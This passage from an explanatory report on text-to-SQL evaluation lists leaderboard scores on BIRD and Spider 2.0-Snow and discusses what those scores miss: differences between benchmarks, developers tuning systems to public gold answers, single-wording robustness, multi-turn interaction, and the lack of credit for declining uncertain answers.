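| BIRD | Agentar-Scale-SQL | 81.67% |
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% |
| BIRD | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | about 72.8% |
| BIRD | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.9% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Native mini | 90.31% |
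| Spider 2.0-Snow | Ask Data (AT&T and RelationalAI) | 86.28% |

*Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) describes a system that generates several queries in different ways and selects one through a tournament. Zhu and colleagues still gave 82% as the top score on BIRD's leaderboard in August 2026. The next three figures come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Google's claim that Gemini-SQL2 ranks first probably refers to a separate ranking for single models, since the overall leader scores higher. The Spider 2.0 scores are from the leaderboard that Lei and colleagues maintain.

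Zhu and colleagues also trained a model, ReViSQL-K2.6, that exceeded the human experts' 92.96% on a different benchmark with expert-verified answers. It generated 16 queries per question and chose one from those that returned the most common result. But the experts' score comes from the original BIRD, so the model and the experts were not tested on the same questions with the same gold queries.

A system that ranks high on one benchmark may do poorly on another. CHESS with GPT-4o tied for first on the corrected BIRD sample but scores 1.28% on Spider 2.0-Snow. Familiarity with a benchmark's conventions can also raise scores. Lei and colleagues released all the gold answers for Spider 2.0 in December 2024 so that developers could test their own systems. Jin and Zhu found seven questions whose gold queries removed quotation marks from the output, although the questions included no such instruction.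 A developer who has studied the answers can build such rules into a system, but a user's question would contain no hint of them.

The leaderboards also use one wording per question, so they can't show a robustness gap or a lack of consistency. Measuring those requires separate tests, such as SQL2NL or the study by Tu and colleagues. Spider 2.0's wording is unusually careful because its creators used LLMs to rephrase the questions for clarity. The rephrasing makes the scoring fairer but removes much of the informal phrasing that a working system would face.

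These scores also don't measure how well a system works with a user over several turns. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026) reports that GPT-5 completed only 8.67% of tasks in one interactive setting and 17.00% in another. Newer models may do much better.

Execution accuracy also gives no credit to a system that declines to answer when it is unsure. Alrashed and colleagues built checks that flagged 64% of the wrong queries from a leading system, partly by translating each query back into ordinary language and comparing the translation with the question. A system that withheld those answers would spare its users many errors they might not notice, but its execution accuracy would not rise, and would fall if the checks also rejected some correct queries.
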